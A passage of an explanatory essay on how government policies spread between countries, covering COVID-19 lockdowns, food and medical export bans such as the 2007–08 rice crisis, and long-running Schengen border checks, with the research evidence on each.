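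Curini also reports that policies spread from the nearest countries rather than from those that had contained the virus best, and concludes that governments were emulating rather than learning. The finding is evidence against learning from results, but weaker evidence against an informational cascade, in which governments follow other governments' earlier choices before anyone knows how they turned out. A government might also have good reason to give more weight to a nearby country's choices, because that country is likely to have similar weather, travel patterns and hospitals.

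### Did neighbours share a policy or an epidemic?

These later results, like the regional pattern of early 2020, could partly reflect an epidemic that neighbours shared. Belgian ministers who saw French hospitals filling up might have closed schools even if France had kept its own open.

Controlling for deaths at home does not remove this problem, because reported deaths lag behind infections and ministers act on what they expect. Governments also received the same news. On 16 March 2020, in the middle of the wave of closures, Imperial College London released a widely read simulation of what lockdown measures might achieve, which would have given many governments the same reason to act at the same time. Sebhatu and colleagues tested for a change after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, and their main results held, but a single date only crudely captures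 a month in which the news worsened almost every day.

One remedy is to add a term to the usual regression for conditions in neighbouring states. This term can account for an outbreak next door, so that the coefficient on the neighbours' policies measures the influence of those policies. In *Spatial econometric modelling of US COVID-19 policy stringency*, Dogbey, Gueye and Peterson (2025) applied this type of model, called a spatial Durbin model, to 48 American states and Washington DC over 61 two-week periods. They attributed about 30% of a state's stringency, on average, to its neighbours. If the neighbours' conditions are poorly measured, the estimate of policy influence may still include some of their effect.

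Another test defined neighbours as states whose governors belonged to the same party. These political neighbours had a larger effect than geographic ones when each was tested separately. A shared epidemic is a poor explanation for this result, because states with governors of the same party can be far apart. But those governors also answer to similar voters and hear the same national leaders, so they might have made similar choices without watching one another.

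*Contagious COVID-19 Policies* reports a similar pattern between countries, using daily data for 2020. Governments followed their geographic neighbours, their political peers and countries that shared their language. Shared infections would not obviously explain the last two links. Together, these studies make it likely that governments influenced one another. Estimates based on geography alone are probably too high because neighbours also shared the epidemic, but nobody can say by how much.

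The same doubt applies to the difference between tightening and relaxing. An outbreak can grow so fast that several neighbouring governments have to act within days, while the decline is usually slower and gives them more choice about when to relax. Governments would then appear to copy one another when tightening but not when relaxing, even if none of them paid attention to the others. Curini and colleagues controlled for the course of the epidemic, but the control has to work equally well when cases are rising and when they are falling.

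### Why restrictions lingered when the theory predicts fragility

If the asymmetry is real, it is hard to explain by information alone. A government that treats a neighbour's closure as evidence for closing should also treat the neighbour's reopening as evidence for reopening. It might reasonably give the reopening less weight, for example if the neighbour reopened under pressure from businesses, but giving it no weight is harder to justify.

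Part of the conflict with the theory disappears because each government in the model decides only once. When new evidence breaks an informational cascade, it changes the choices of governments that have yet to decide, but earlier choices stand. The growers in New Mexico could abandon the hybrid quickly because they had to choose their seed again every season, whereas a restriction without an end date never forces a government to decide again. The antismoking rules fit this well, since the influence of the bigger city's example weakened within a few years but the rules it had encouraged stayed in place.

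This explanation works less well for lockdowns, because governments revised them repeatedly and so had many chances to take account of new evidence. But a restriction can limit the evidence that a government gets. If schools are closed and infections fall, the government cannot easily tell whether the closure was responsible. The best way to find out is to watch a similar country that has reopened, yet neighbours' relaxations seemed to have no effect on governments' decisions.

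Curini offers three explanations in the IREF summary. Emergency committees, prominent experts and recipients of emergency spending had an interest in continuing the measures. Governments and the public overestimated the risks of reopening and underestimated the costs of staying closed. Leaders who had spent months defending strict rules feared that a reversal would make them look incompetent. The link between neighbours' stringency scores does not test these interpretations. A more direct test would compare countries that set up special committees with similar countries that did not.

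The first and third explanations describe exit costs like those that kept nine states restricting in the threshold model after the first mover had repealed. Fear of blame is another reason governments copy closures more readily than reopenings. A government that stays open after its neighbour closes looks reckless, but one that stays closed after its neighbour reopens may only look cautious. If a government reopens and people die, voters can connect the deaths to the decision. The harm from another month of closed schools is spread over many families and years, and is harder to trace to a minister.

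Ski resorts provide one example, though it is only a single case. In the winter of 2020–21, Switzerland reopened its resorts while Italy kept its own closed under similar conditions. Curini argues that Italy was less confident it could cope if infections surged. If he is right, Italy had a sound reason not to follow its neighbour, because reopening was riskier for Italy than for Switzerland.

That possibility also makes it harder to tell whether the restrictions lasted too long. Curini and colleagues say in their article that governments might have repealed some measures too late. The IREF summary makes the stronger claim that governments probably erred towards rules that were too strict and lasted too long. To show that, one would have to estimate how many infections each measure was still preventing in each country and how much harm it was causing. A government's failure to follow its neighbour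 out of lockdown suggests that it kept restrictions too long mainly where the two countries faced the same risks.

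## Why do export bans on food and medical goods spread, and how do they end?

A rice exporter that follows another exporter's ban may only be reacting to the price, whereas a government that follows its neighbour into lockdown may be unsure what works. The first ban takes rice out of world trade, so foreign buyers offer more for what is left. Merchants in countries that still allow exports then sell more of their rice abroad, and customers at home have to match the foreign price. A government that wants to keep rice cheap for its own people may then restrict exports too, which raises the world price again.

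### How the price spiral works

Giordani, Rocha and Ruta model this spiral in *Food Prices and the Multiplier Effect of Trade Policy* (2016). They assume loss aversion, meaning that people mind falling below their usual standard of living more than they enjoy rising above it. When food costs more than a certain reference price, families suffer an extra loss. A government that cares about their welfare will try to prevent this loss, and can do so by taxing exports. Merchants then earn only the world price minus the tax when they sell abroad, so they accept that lower price at home. Without loss aversion, a small country in the model would leave trade free at any world price, and no spiral would start.

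Let p be the world price, p̄ the reference price and t the export tax. The government's best tax is

t = p − p̄

which keeps the price at home exactly at the reference level. If the world price climbs beyond a critical point, full protection costs more than it is worth, and the government protects consumers only in part.

The taxes also reduce exports, and this raises the world price. If p₀ is the world price without any taxes, then

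p = p₀ + ηt

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the exporters' common tax ends up in the world price. Putting the two equations together gives t = (p₀ − p̄)/(1 − η).

Suppose the reference price is $400 a tonne, a bad harvest raises the world price to $440, and η is 0.5. Each exporter first sets a tax of $40. Together these taxes push the world price to $460, so each exporter needs a tax of $60, which pushes the price to $470, and so on. The process ends with a tax of $80 and a world price of $480. The harvest caused half of the $80 increase, and the governments caused the other half by responding to it and to each other.

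Importers can add to the same spiral by cutting tariffs or subsidising food. If every exporter and importer tries to hold its own price fixed, η reaches 1 and no tax is high enough to do so, because there is less food and somebody has to eat less. Martin and Anderson (2011), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, compare this to a stadium crowd that stands up for a better view, where nobody sees any better and anyone who stays seated sees worse.

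A large exporter has a second motive to restrict exports, because selling less raises the price it receives. This motive alone would make one exporter respond only weakly to another. In an example from Giordani and colleagues, two large exporters face supply and import demand that respond equally to price. When one raises its export tax by $30, the other raises its own by $2 if it only wants a better price for its exports, and by $10 if it is protecting its consumers. The taxes are strategic complements in both cases, but loss aversion makes the response five times as large.

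The spiral should be weaker when exporters differ, because fewer of them will reach their reference prices at the same time.

### Did governments respond to one another?

*Food Prices and the Multiplier Effect of Export Policy* (Giordani, Rocha and Ruta, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, tested the idea on 125 countries and 29 foods from 2008 to 2010. The data contained 85 export restrictions, almost half of them outright bans. Doubling the share of a food's world trade already under restriction raised the probability of a new restriction by about 2%, or about 4% for staples such as rice and wheat.

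Large exporters, with more than a tenth of world sales in a food, accounted for most of this. Smaller exporters, analysed separately, showed no clear reaction. Giordani and colleagues think this is because large exporters of a food usually eat a lot of it too, while many small exporters have few consumers to protect because their own people hardly eat the food they sell.

The 2016 version covered 77 countries and 33 foods from 2008 to 2011. It counted 281 measures, both export restrictions and cuts in import barriers, and recorded whether each country had one in force on each food in each month. When other countries' measures covered one more percentage point of world trade in a food, the probability that a country had a measure on that food rose by 0.05 percentage points in one statistical model and by about 0.6 in another. Because these estimates differ about twelvefold, they are better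 evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

Causation could also run both ways, since each country's measures affect the others. So Giordani and colleagues looked for events that would change foreign policies for unrelated reasons, such as approaching elections in the three largest trading countries. Using these events, they estimated an average effect of 0.46 percentage points, with 0.56 for large exporters and 0.37 for large importers.

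This method assumes that governments facing an election give in to farmers, who dislike limits on exports, but India did the opposite before its 2008 and 2009 elections. The 2016 version also counts every month a measure was in force, so it mixes decisions to impose restrictions with failures to lift them. The 2012 version is better evidence of spread because it looked at new or tighter restrictions.

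One result fits the model less well than Giordani and colleagues suggest. In the model, foreign restrictions matter to a government only because they raise the world price, so they should make no difference if the price stays the same. But when both were included in the analysis, foreign restrictions still made a difference, and the effect of the price shrank. Poor price data may explain this, especially for rice, which comes in many qualities. But governments may also have feared further price rises, or taken other countries' bans as a sign of a coming shortage.

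Both versions also estimate how much the measures raised world prices. In the 2016 version, each additional percentage point of trade in a staple food covered by the measures raised its world price by 1.1% to 2.8%. The 2012 version also gives 1.1%, but for all foods and for a 1% increase in the share of trade covered, such as from 20% to 20.2%. The 2012 claim is therefore much stronger, despite the similar figures.

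Martin and Anderson instead measured how far domestic prices had fallen behind world prices. The world price of rice rose by 127% between 2005 and 2008, and they attribute about 45% of the increase to changes in trade barriers. For wheat, whose price rose by 114%, the share was about 30%. These figures include importers' tariff cuts, so they do not measure the effect of export bans alone. They also depend on price data for developing countries that Martin and Anderson describe as less reliable for the last few years.

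### The rice crisis of 2007–08

Rice is an especially informative case because no harvest failure explains its price rise in 2007–08. World production that year was the largest on record, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *What's Behind the Surge in Global Rice Prices?* (2008), which names export restrictions as the most important cause. World stocks had grown from a low of 73 million tonnes in 2004–05 to 78.5 million, Rice Today reported.

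Slayton (2009), in *Rice Crisis Forensics*, reconstructs most of the sequence:

- October 2007: India stopped exporting all rice except basmati, an expensive aromatic variety. Three weeks later it allowed sales above a minimum price of $425 a tonne, about $100 more than similar Pakistani rice cost. Vietnam also restricted new sales that autumn.
- December 2007 to March 2008: India raised its minimum price to $500, then $650 and finally $1,000.
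- March 2008: Vietnam again stopped new sales. Egypt banned exports, and near the end of the month Cambodia banned them for two months, as Dialogue Earth's *The rise of rice rustling along with prices* recounts.
- 1 April 2008: India returned to a full ban, with some exemptions.
- Mid-April 2008: The Philippines, which depended on imports, paid up to $1,220 a tonne, over $500 more than it had paid about a month before.

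India and Vietnam supplied 34% of world rice exports in 2007. The price of a standard grade of Thai rice rose from $375 a tonne at the start of 2008 to about $1,100 in April. Expensive oil and a weak dollar contributed, but Slayton mainly blames the export restrictions and panicked buying by the Philippines.

India restricted exports first, mainly for domestic reasons. Its large wheat imports of the previous year had been unpopular, and elections were coming. By keeping rice at home, the government could feed people without buying so much foreign wheat. When India first restricted exports, its retail rice prices were less than 10% higher than a year earlier. The price spiral better explains the later restrictions in other countries, since India's withdrawal had left buyers competing for the remaining supply.

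Thailand, the largest rice exporter, did not follow. It shipped a record of more than 0.9 million tonnes a month in the first seven months of 2008, according to Poapongsakorn. Thailand grows far more rice than it eats, and the high price earned its farmers and traders a lot of money. But it added to the nervousness by talking about a cartel of rice exporters and by being slow to sell government stocks. The United States also kept its exports open.

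Rice prices began to fall in May. On 5 May the Philippines abandoned a large purchase. Within little more than a week, the United States gave Japan permission to re-export over 1.5 million tonnes of imported rice, and Pakistan confirmed that it had another million tonnes to sell. Japan had bought the rice to meet its WTO commitments and could not sell it abroad without American consent. KUNC's *How Fear Drove World Rice Markets Insane* (2011) reports that the announcement of the Japanese deal was enough to start the fall in prices. Slayton, who had lobbied for the deal alongside the economist Peter Timmer, attributes the fall only partly to it.

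About a month later, the Philippines bought what it still needed at a price more than $275 a tonne below April's. On the same day, Vietnam cancelled its ban on sales, ending a second closure that had lasted about three months. By mid-December the Thai price had fallen to $515 a tonne.

India kept its ban long after the danger it was meant to prevent had passed. The government first said it had to wait for the monsoon, then for the harvest. Both turned out well, and by October 2008 the state held 2.7 million tonnes more rice than its reserve rules required. Ministers then said they could not reopen exports while inflation was above 10%. In March 2009, with inflation at 3%, they again refused to lift even part of the ban. India did not generally allow exports of ordinary rice again until September 2011, almost three and a half years after the full ban began.

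### Why later food bans spread less

In *Covid-19 and Food Protectionism*, Espitia, Rocha and Ruta (2020) feared that export restrictions would spiral again. More than 20 governments had restricted food exports by the end of April 2020. In their main scenario, disruption from COVID-19 alone would raise food prices by 4% on average, and escalating export restrictions would bring the increase to 12.9%.

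The escalation did not happen. *Role of International Price and Domestic Inflation in Triggering Export Restrictions* (Mamun and Laborde, 2024) uses a tracker that measures the share of traded calories under restriction each week. In 2020 this share climbed quickly from mid-March, peaked in mid-May and had dropped sharply by about the start of July, roughly 16 weeks after the climb began. Stocks of the main grains were 70–100% higher relative to consumption than in the late 2000s, as Espitia and colleagues had noted, and oil was cheap. Governments therefore had less reason to fear shortages.

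Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 threatened supply more directly, because the two countries accounted for about 12% of the calories traded worldwide. By 2 June, 34 countries had restricted exports of food or fertiliser, according to the World Bank's *How export restrictions are impacting global food prices* (2022). Two-thirds of the 74 measures then active were full bans. The World Bank estimated that bans on wheat exports, above all Russia's, had raised the wheat price by 9%. The share of trade under restriction fell quickly as food prices fell later in the year.

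It is hard to say whether more countries restricted food exports in 2022 than in the earlier crisis. Food Security Portal's *When Policy Responses Make Things Worse* counts 28 countries in 2022 and 16 in 2007–08, but the World Bank counts 36 over the longer period from 2008 to 2012.

India banned exports of ordinary white rice on 20 July 2023, when its food prices were rising by as much as 11.5% a year. In August the world price of rice reached its highest level in about 15 years. A few countries with small shares of the market, including Russia and the United Arab Emirates, imposed their own bans, but Thailand and Vietnam kept exporting.

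Thailand was repeating what it had done in 2008, so the change in Vietnam's behaviour needs more explanation. Both countries stood to gain from selling rice at high prices and taking over India's customers, but that had been true of Vietnam in 2008 too. The difference in 2023 was that Vietnam's own consumers were under less pressure. Consumer prices there rose by only about 3% that year, compared with about 23% in 2008. The shock from abroad was also smaller. The world price of rice rose by less than a third in the weeks around the Indian ban, whereas in 2008 it had tripled in under four months. India's ban left out parboiled rice, which made up a large part of its exports, and its government held large stocks, so traders had some reason to expect that it would eventually sell.

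Mamun and Laborde provide some wider evidence that domestic prices matter. In data on export restrictions from 2007 to 2022, domestic inflation predicted restrictions better than world prices did. A typical increase in food inflation (one standard deviation) raised the probability of a restriction by about 5%, while a typical increase in a food's world price raised it by 0.5% at most. However, food inflation partly results from world prices, and their calculation leaves out other countries' restrictions, so it doesn't test the spiral directly. The result also depends on the method. In an earlier analysis described by Food Security Portal, food inflation stopped being a main driver once the model included income, population density and trade, and world prices mattered instead.

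India replaced its ban with a minimum export price on 28 September 2024, after about 14 months, and dropped the minimum the following month.

### Masks and medical supplies in 2020

In March 2020, governments feared they could not get masks at any price. France requisitioned its masks on 3 March, and Germany banned exports of protective equipment the next day, while Italian hospitals were running short. By late April, the WTO secretariat had counted 80 countries and customs territories with export restrictions introduced because of the pandemic, mostly on medical goods.

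The number is much larger than for any of the food crises, but it is weaker evidence of a cascade because countries all suddenly needed masks at the same time. Still, each ban worsened the shortage for countries that relied on imports and gave countries with spare masks another reason to keep them.

The EU dealt with this problem among its own members by moving the restriction to its outer border. From 15 March, firms needed a licence to export protective equipment outside the EU. Germany could then let masks go to Italy with less fear that traders would resell them outside the EU, and it withdrew its national ban on 19 March. The licensing rule ran for six weeks and was followed by a narrower one, which the EU let lapse after 30 days, on 25 May. The scheme lasted about ten weeks in all, but other governments' measures had no common end date, so that length is not necessarily typical.

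### Do prices, bargains or trade rules end the bans?

Falling prices are the best general explanation for how food bans end. In 2008 the price of rice peaked around the start of May, and Vietnam did not reopen until mid-June, so its reopening cannot have started the fall. Vietnam also reopened while India was still closed, so it was probably responding to the price rather than to the number of other countries with bans. Once a few exporters have reopened, the spiral can run in reverse, because their additional sales lower the price and give other governments less reason to restrict.

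Governments do not always lift export bans when prices fall, as India showed in 2009, or reimpose them when prices rise. Food prices climbed in the second half of 2020, after most of the restrictions had ended, but no second wave of comparable size followed that year. By then governments had seen that food was still reaching their shops, and they may have been less afraid of running out.

Bargaining did more to lower prices than to persuade governments to lift their bans. The United States and Japan lowered rice prices by agreeing to put more rice on the market, but neither had banned exports. Importers that negotiated with India mostly got exemptions from its ban. Bangladesh, for example, secured a promise of 500,000 tonnes in December 2007, but Slayton reports that India delivered only 100,000 tonnes at the first agreed price and did not complete the shipments until a year later. The EU's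 scheme for masks did get members to lift restrictions on one another, but they already shared a market and a common authority that could control the external border.

WTO rules have had little visible effect. They generally forbid export bans and quotas, but they allow temporary ones to prevent or relieve critical shortages of food and other essential goods, without specifying how long a temporary measure may last. Export taxes face even fewer limits. Most countries have accepted no ceiling on them, and Giordani and colleagues note in the 2012 version of their paper that a government can raise such a tax at any time and keep it for as long as it likes. In June 2022, during a new wave of bans, trade ministers meeting at the WTO agreed that governments imposing restrictions should consider the effect on other countries. The World Bank pointed out that the ministers did not commit to avoiding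 restrictions.

Whether stricter rules would help depends partly on which countries are restricting. In the 2016 model, small exporters have nothing to gain from an agreement, because the policy best for each of them is also best for the world. Large exporters and importers would gain, because without one, each ignores the harm it does to others by moving the world price. The 2012 version recommends negotiated ceilings on export taxes. A ceiling would limit how far taxes could rise in each round of the spiral, but it would not require a government to remove a tax already below it.

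## Why do some cascades of border controls last for years?

Most food export bans ended within months, once prices fell. The border checks that Germany, Austria, Sweden and Denmark brought back in 2015 and early 2016 were still in force in November 2026, long after the refugee movement that prompted them had shrunk.

Schengen members may bring back passport checks at their shared borders only for a limited time, as a last resort, when they face a serious threat to public policy or internal security.

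### How the checks spread

Germany started checking travellers on 13 September 2015, mainly at its border with Austria. Austria started on 16 September and Slovenia on 17 September, according to the EU's register, *Member States’ notifications of the temporary reintroduction of border control* (2026). Most refugees were then travelling from Greece through the Balkans to Germany, so the checks spread back along the route one country at a time. That order suggests governments feared people would get stuck on their territory. If the crowds had overwhelmed one country after another, the countries nearest Greece should have acted first. Hungary doesn't fit this pattern, because it began building a fence on its Serbian border that summer, before Germany acted.

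Sweden began checks on 12 November 2015 and Norway on 26 November. Sweden's identity checks of January 2016 prompted Denmark to introduce its own. France also announced checks from 13 November, but for a UN climate conference. After terrorists attacked Paris that evening, France kept the checks under a state of emergency, and it would probably have done so whatever Germany did.

Along the Balkan part of the route, governments closed borders outright. Hungary sealed its border with Serbia on 15 September 2015, and people went through Croatia instead. In mid-October it sealed its border with Croatia too, and they went through Slovenia. In November, Slovenia, Croatia, Serbia and Macedonia began to admit only Syrians, Iraqis and Afghans. Austria capped daily entries in February 2016, and Macedonia soon turned Afghans away. On 9 March Slovenia stopped letting people through without valid papers,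 and Croatia, Serbia and Macedonia immediately did the same.

Serbia said it could not become a holding centre for refugees refused by countries further along the route. Denmark had raised the same worry about Copenhagen in January. Greece had the most to fear, because it had no neighbour to pass the problem to. Its prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, protested that Greece would not become a warehouse for people, but more than 10,000 people were soon camped at the closed Macedonian border.

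The last step was closer to an agreement than to a cascade, since Austria and the Balkan states had met in Vienna in late February, without Greece, to coordinate their measures. It is also hard to say how much the closures reduced arrivals, because on 18 March the EU and Turkey agreed that Turkey would take back people who crossed to the Greek islands.

### New reasons for old checks

In May 2016 the Council, where the EU's governments meet, recommended that Austria, Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Norway continue their checks for up to six months, and it then renewed the recommendation three times. Rethemnos News' *Παρατείνονται για 3 μήνες οι έλεγχοι στα εσωτερικά σύνορα της ΕΕ* (2016) reported that the Council added three months in November 2016 even though the Commission had found that the situation was gradually stabilising. In May 2017 the Council allowed up to six months more. The five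 states had to consider alternatives first, review the need for checks every week and report to Brussels every month, according to Origo's *Meghosszabbíthatják az ideiglenes ellenőrzést több uniós belső határon* (2017).

The weekly reviews did not end the checks, perhaps because the governments reviewing the checks were the ones that wanted them. When the last recommendation expired in November 2017, all five governments continued the checks under their own authority.

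Most of the states also changed their reasons for the controls over time. The table compares the reasons six states gave at the start with those they gave in 2026.

| State | First checks | Reason at the start | Main reasons in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 13 September 2015 | Large numbers seeking protection | Irregular migration, smuggling, strain on asylum reception |
| Austria | 16 September 2015 | Large numbers seeking protection | Migration along the Balkan routes, strain on asylum reception, wars in Ukraine and the Middle East |
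| Sweden | 12 November 2015 | Unprecedented influx of people | Organised crime, foreign states' use of gangs, violent Islamist groups |
| France | 13 November 2015 | UN climate conference | Jihadist threats, antisemitic attacks, people smuggling |
| Norway | 26 November 2015 | Unexpected flow of migrants | Threats to the energy sector, Russian sabotage |
| Denmark | 4 January 2016 | Unexpected flow of migrants | Russian sabotage, terrorism, organised crime |

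Denmark did not mention migration in its notification of July 2026. The Danish checks have therefore outlasted the reason for them, which makes them stable in one sense, although Sweden has never lifted its own. In November 2019 Denmark extended its checks to its border with Sweden, citing organised crime from there, so the follower was restricting entry from the first mover.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in April 2022 that a member state may keep temporary checks for at most six months per threat, and that only a new threat justifies an extension. The court did not directly decide whether any particular country's current checks were legal. By that November, Germany, Austria, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and France had extended theirs twice since the ruling, according to DW's *Schengen states extend border checks, ignoring EU court* (2022). The ruling gives governments a motive to describe an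 old threat as a new one, though Denmark had changed its stated reason from migration to terrorism and crime well before the ruling.

A 2024 reform of the border code set longer limits. A state that can foresee a threat may now introduce checks for up to six months at a time and two years in all. In exceptional circumstances it may extend them twice by six months, for a total of three years, as UA.News' *Border checks will continue in 2027 in the seven Schengen countries* (2026) explains. In its opinions of June 2026, the Commission recommended that all nine states it had assessed work towards lifting their checks.

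By 4 November 2026 two of the nine had done so. Slovenia ended its checks in June and the Netherlands at the end of September. The other seven (Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Norway and Sweden) were still checking travellers, as was Poland. Seven of these eight had told the Commission they would continue into 2027. Germany's current period runs to 15 March 2027, two and a half years after it extended checks to all its land borders.

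### When a neighbour answers back

Germany had been checking travellers from Poland since October 2023, and by mid-2025 Polish politicians were complaining that German police were sending migrants back across the border. On 7 July 2025 Poland started its own checks on the German border. In its notification that October, Poland cited a significant increase in illegal migrants on its side of the border, which it called a disproportionate burden.

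Poland's checks on its border with Germany could be retaliation, but deflection explains them at least as well. Poland introduced checks on its border with Lithuania on the same day, because migrants were arriving that way from Belarus, and Lithuania had done nothing to provoke it. Poland was probably trying to avoid being where migrants ended up after Germany refused them. A year later, Germany and Poland were both still checking their shared border, one in each direction.

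Spain's response to Italian border checks in the summer of 2026 was a clearer case of retaliation. At the end of July, about 72,000 people crossed from Morocco into Ceuta, a Spanish enclave on the African coast. Italy began checking arrivals from Spain by air and sea on 1 August. Spain objected that onward movement to Italy was "practically zero" and that some 70,000 of the migrants had already gone back (Mcmurtry, 2026, *Spain to impose checks on travelers from Italy*). Italy rejected a deadline set by Spain, which then began checking arrivals from Italy on 8 August. Spain said it would keep its measures in place as long as Italy did the same (Reuters, 2026, *Spain to establish border controls on travellers from Italy amid migration dispute*).

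Both countries had dropped these checks by early November. Spain had made its checks conditional on Italy's, so Italy could end them by dropping its own. Poland attached no such condition to its checks on the German border, and the Belarusian problem would have remained even if Germany had ended its checks.

In its official notification, Spain cited a threat from large-scale movements of migrants within the Schengen area, in much the same words as Italy, and did not mention retaliation. The reasons listed in *Member States’ notifications of the temporary reintroduction of border control*, including those in the table above, may therefore not be the real motives.

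### How many people do the checks turn away?

When Hungary closed its border with Croatia, thousands of people changed their route within days. Most Schengen checks are much weaker. Police stop some vehicles and wave the rest through, so the checks may deflect very few people.

The Dutch checks are a useful test because the government published figures. Between 9 December 2024 and 30 September 2026, officers checked about 182,700 people at land borders, not counting train passengers, and refused entry to 650, according to IamExpat's *The Netherlands ends border controls but checks continue in 2026* (2026). That is about 30 refusals a month, or at most one for every 280 people checked. The refusals don't include people who heard about the checks and chose another country, but this group was probably small too. *EU says no to Dutch request for extension of extra border controls* (Jacobs, 2026)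 reports that the Commission put the total reduction in migration pressure at less than 1%. The Dutch Court of Audit had already found that such checks did not reduce migration.

If other countries' checks work like the Dutch ones, deflection can explain how the cascade began in 2015 but not why the checks remain. A neighbour that receives 30 extra people a month has little reason to restrict in response, though it may still do so if voters believe the number is much larger. German police turned away far more people than Dutch officers did, so the Dutch result may not hold for Poland.

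### The closures of 2020

The pandemic produced a faster cascade. Austria began checks on its border with Italy on 11 March 2020, and by 20 March 13 Schengen states had introduced new checks. The European Parliament's research service counted 16 by 21 April (EPRS 2020).

*Contagious Policies?* (Rausis and Hoffmeyer-Zlotnik, 2021) compiled the mobility restrictions of the EU states, their close partners and the United Kingdom during the first wave of COVID-19. Most countries acted within a few days of one another. They restricted movement inside the country before movement across its borders, but kept the border measures for longer. The paper found only tentative evidence that governments influenced one another, mainly in the timing of their restrictions.

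The border measures may have lasted longer because they bothered fewer voters. A family notices every day that a school is closed, while a closed border mostly affects foreigners, commuters and people with relatives abroad. Governments probably did not keep the border closures because they worked better than domestic measures. *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* (Shiraef, Friesen and colleagues, 2022) compared countries that closed their borders with similar countries that did not, allowing for domestic lockdowns. It found no evidence that the closures slowed the virus, but a strong association between lockdowns and slower spread. The closures had many exemptions, and most came after the virus had already entered the country, so an early and complete closure might still help. Officials in mid-2020 also did not have this evidence.

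Countries seem to have watched the places their visitors came from. Bickley, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *How does globalization affect COVID-19 responses?*, studied travel restrictions in 185 countries from January to October 2020. For each country i they calculated

foreign strictness = sum over other countries j of (share of i's visitors who come from j) × (strictness of j's travel rules, from 0 to 4)

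If 60% of a country's visitors come from a state that has closed its borders completely (scored 4) and 40% from one with no restrictions (scored 0), the measure equals 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4. This measure better explained when countries adopted restrictions than versions that defined neighbours in other ways.

Tourists can carry a virus, so tourism links also measure exposure to infection. Bickley and colleagues controlled for this using case counts from the countries that visitors came from, but those counts were poor in early 2020. Tourism links may also matter because when the countries that supply most of a state's tourists forbid travel, its hotels are empty anyway, and it loses less revenue by closing its own border. Restrictions would then be strategic complements even without deflection or learning.

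The number of complete border closures worldwide fell from a peak of 154 in the spring of 2020 to 50 in December, according to Shiraef and colleagues. Partial closures fell more slowly and increased again that December.

Coordination may have helped EU countries reopen their borders. In *Pandemic bordering in the European Union*, Freudlsperger, Lipps and colleagues (2023) scored how strictly France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland limited entry at the end of each month from December 2019 to July 2022. The scores followed infections, deaths and the EU's non-binding recommendations, but did not vary systematically with the government's ideology or the amount of domestic conflict over the pandemic. The EU tended to recommend opening when the pandemic was easing, so its influence is hard to separate from that of the virus, and with only 160 monthly observations, statistical controls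 can only partly do so. But a common recommendation at least gave governments a date on which they could reopen together. In June 2020 the Commission urged members to finish lifting their internal checks by the 15th, and Germany's pandemic checks ran until that day.

Germany also had migration checks on the Austrian border, in place since 2015, and these continued after 15 June. The same government, at the same border and under the same EU law, ended one restriction within about three months and kept the other for more than a decade.

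### Why did the migration checks outlast the arrivals?

The pandemic closures probably ended sooner partly because they did more harm. They stopped most travellers, which hurt businesses and border towns immediately, while spot checks cause traffic jams. The pandemic notifications also typically ran for ten to thirty days, compared with six months for most migration checks, so ministers had to defend them more often. The weekly reviews of 2016 and 2017 suggest that frequent review alone is not enough to end controls.

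How long checks last also depends on whether anyone can tell that the threat is over. In April 2025 Slovakia started checks on its borders with Hungary and Austria to contain foot-and-mouth disease among cattle. It had given notice that they would last until 7 July but ended them on 21 May. Infections can be counted, in cattle and in people, so a government that keeps its checks after new infections stop has to explain why. There is no similar way to show that "possible sabotage" has ended. A vague threat makes it easy for a government to keep checks, but the government can still lift them. Slovenia lifted its checks even though the threats it had cited, which were terrorism, organised crime and Russian "hybrid threats", had not ended.

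Domestic politics plays a part. Alexander Dobrindt, the German interior minister, said he would keep the checks beyond two years despite the fall in asylum seekers, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission recommends Member States lift border controls*. The interior minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, which borders the Netherlands and Belgium, also opposed ending them, though he said he was no great fan of border controls.

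In both Slovenia and the Netherlands, the people who ended border checks had not introduced them, so they could drop the policy without admitting a mistake of their own. Slovenia's new government lifted its checks, as Večernji list's *Slovenija povukla važan potez prema Hrvatskoj, oglasio se i Plenković* (2026) reported, even though its leader, Janez Janša, is a right-wing politician. In the Netherlands, a minister from the PVV, an anti-immigration party, had introduced the checks, and a later minister, Bart van den Brink, ended them. He preferred mobile checks, which he considered better targeted. But a change of government does not guarantee that checks will end. Germany has had two since 2015, in 2021 and 2025, and has more checks now than before either.

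Weak enforcement lets governments keep the checks. The European Commission can comment on a member's decision but "cannot veto" it, according to its notice on the rules, *EU Member States*. It could take a government to court, but by November 2022 it had not done so over any of the long-running checks. Leon Züllig, a legal researcher, told DW that the issue was "just too politically sensitive". In 2021 the Commission had acknowledged that members were breaking the rules and suggested that the rules might be inadequate.

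Every Schengen member faces the same weak enforcement, yet most run no border checks. The Netherlands asked for more time in 2026. The Commission's reply amounted to "preferably not", but the Dutch continued their checks until 30 September, the date their minister already had in mind. The Commission's opinion may have made the decision easier to defend at home, but it did not force the Dutch to stop. The same opinion did not keep Denmark, Norway or Sweden from announcing another six months of checks.

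The remaining explanation is that no country wants to lift its controls first. If Austria stops checking while Germany continues, people Germany turns back will collect in Austria, and more may enter from the south. This is the threshold model in reverse, with each state waiting for the others to lift their controls.

Some governments have lifted border checks before their neighbours did. Slovenia introduced checks on its borders with Croatia and Hungary in October 2023, after Italy had introduced them on the Slovenian border, and gave the same reasons as Italy (Besic 2026, *Brisel i Hrvatska pozdravili ukidanje graničnih kontrola*). It lifted them in June 2026, while Italy and Austria were still checking people at the Slovenian border. Slovenia had strong reason to fear lifting its checks first, because migrants who entered could still get stuck there. The Netherlands also lifted its checks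 while Germany kept its own on the Dutch border. Either these governments did not expect many people to come, or they thought the checks would not stop them. Fear of lifting checks first may be stronger in Germany, where many asylum seekers want to settle, than in Slovenia, which most of them only cross.

Slovenia and the Netherlands replaced their border controls with more police checks near the border. Slovenia promised more random checks there and on transit routes. The Dutch military police may now stop vehicles within 20 kilometres of the border for up to 120 hours a month on the same road, instead of 90. Sweden made a similar exchange in 2017. The Commission encourages such replacements because, as it noted in its June opinions, most of the remaining border checks already resemble ordinary police work. Replacing controls also makes it less risky for a government to lift them before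 its neighbours do, because if arrivals later rise, it can say that it never stopped checking.

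## Do other states follow when one gives up a weapon or a test first?

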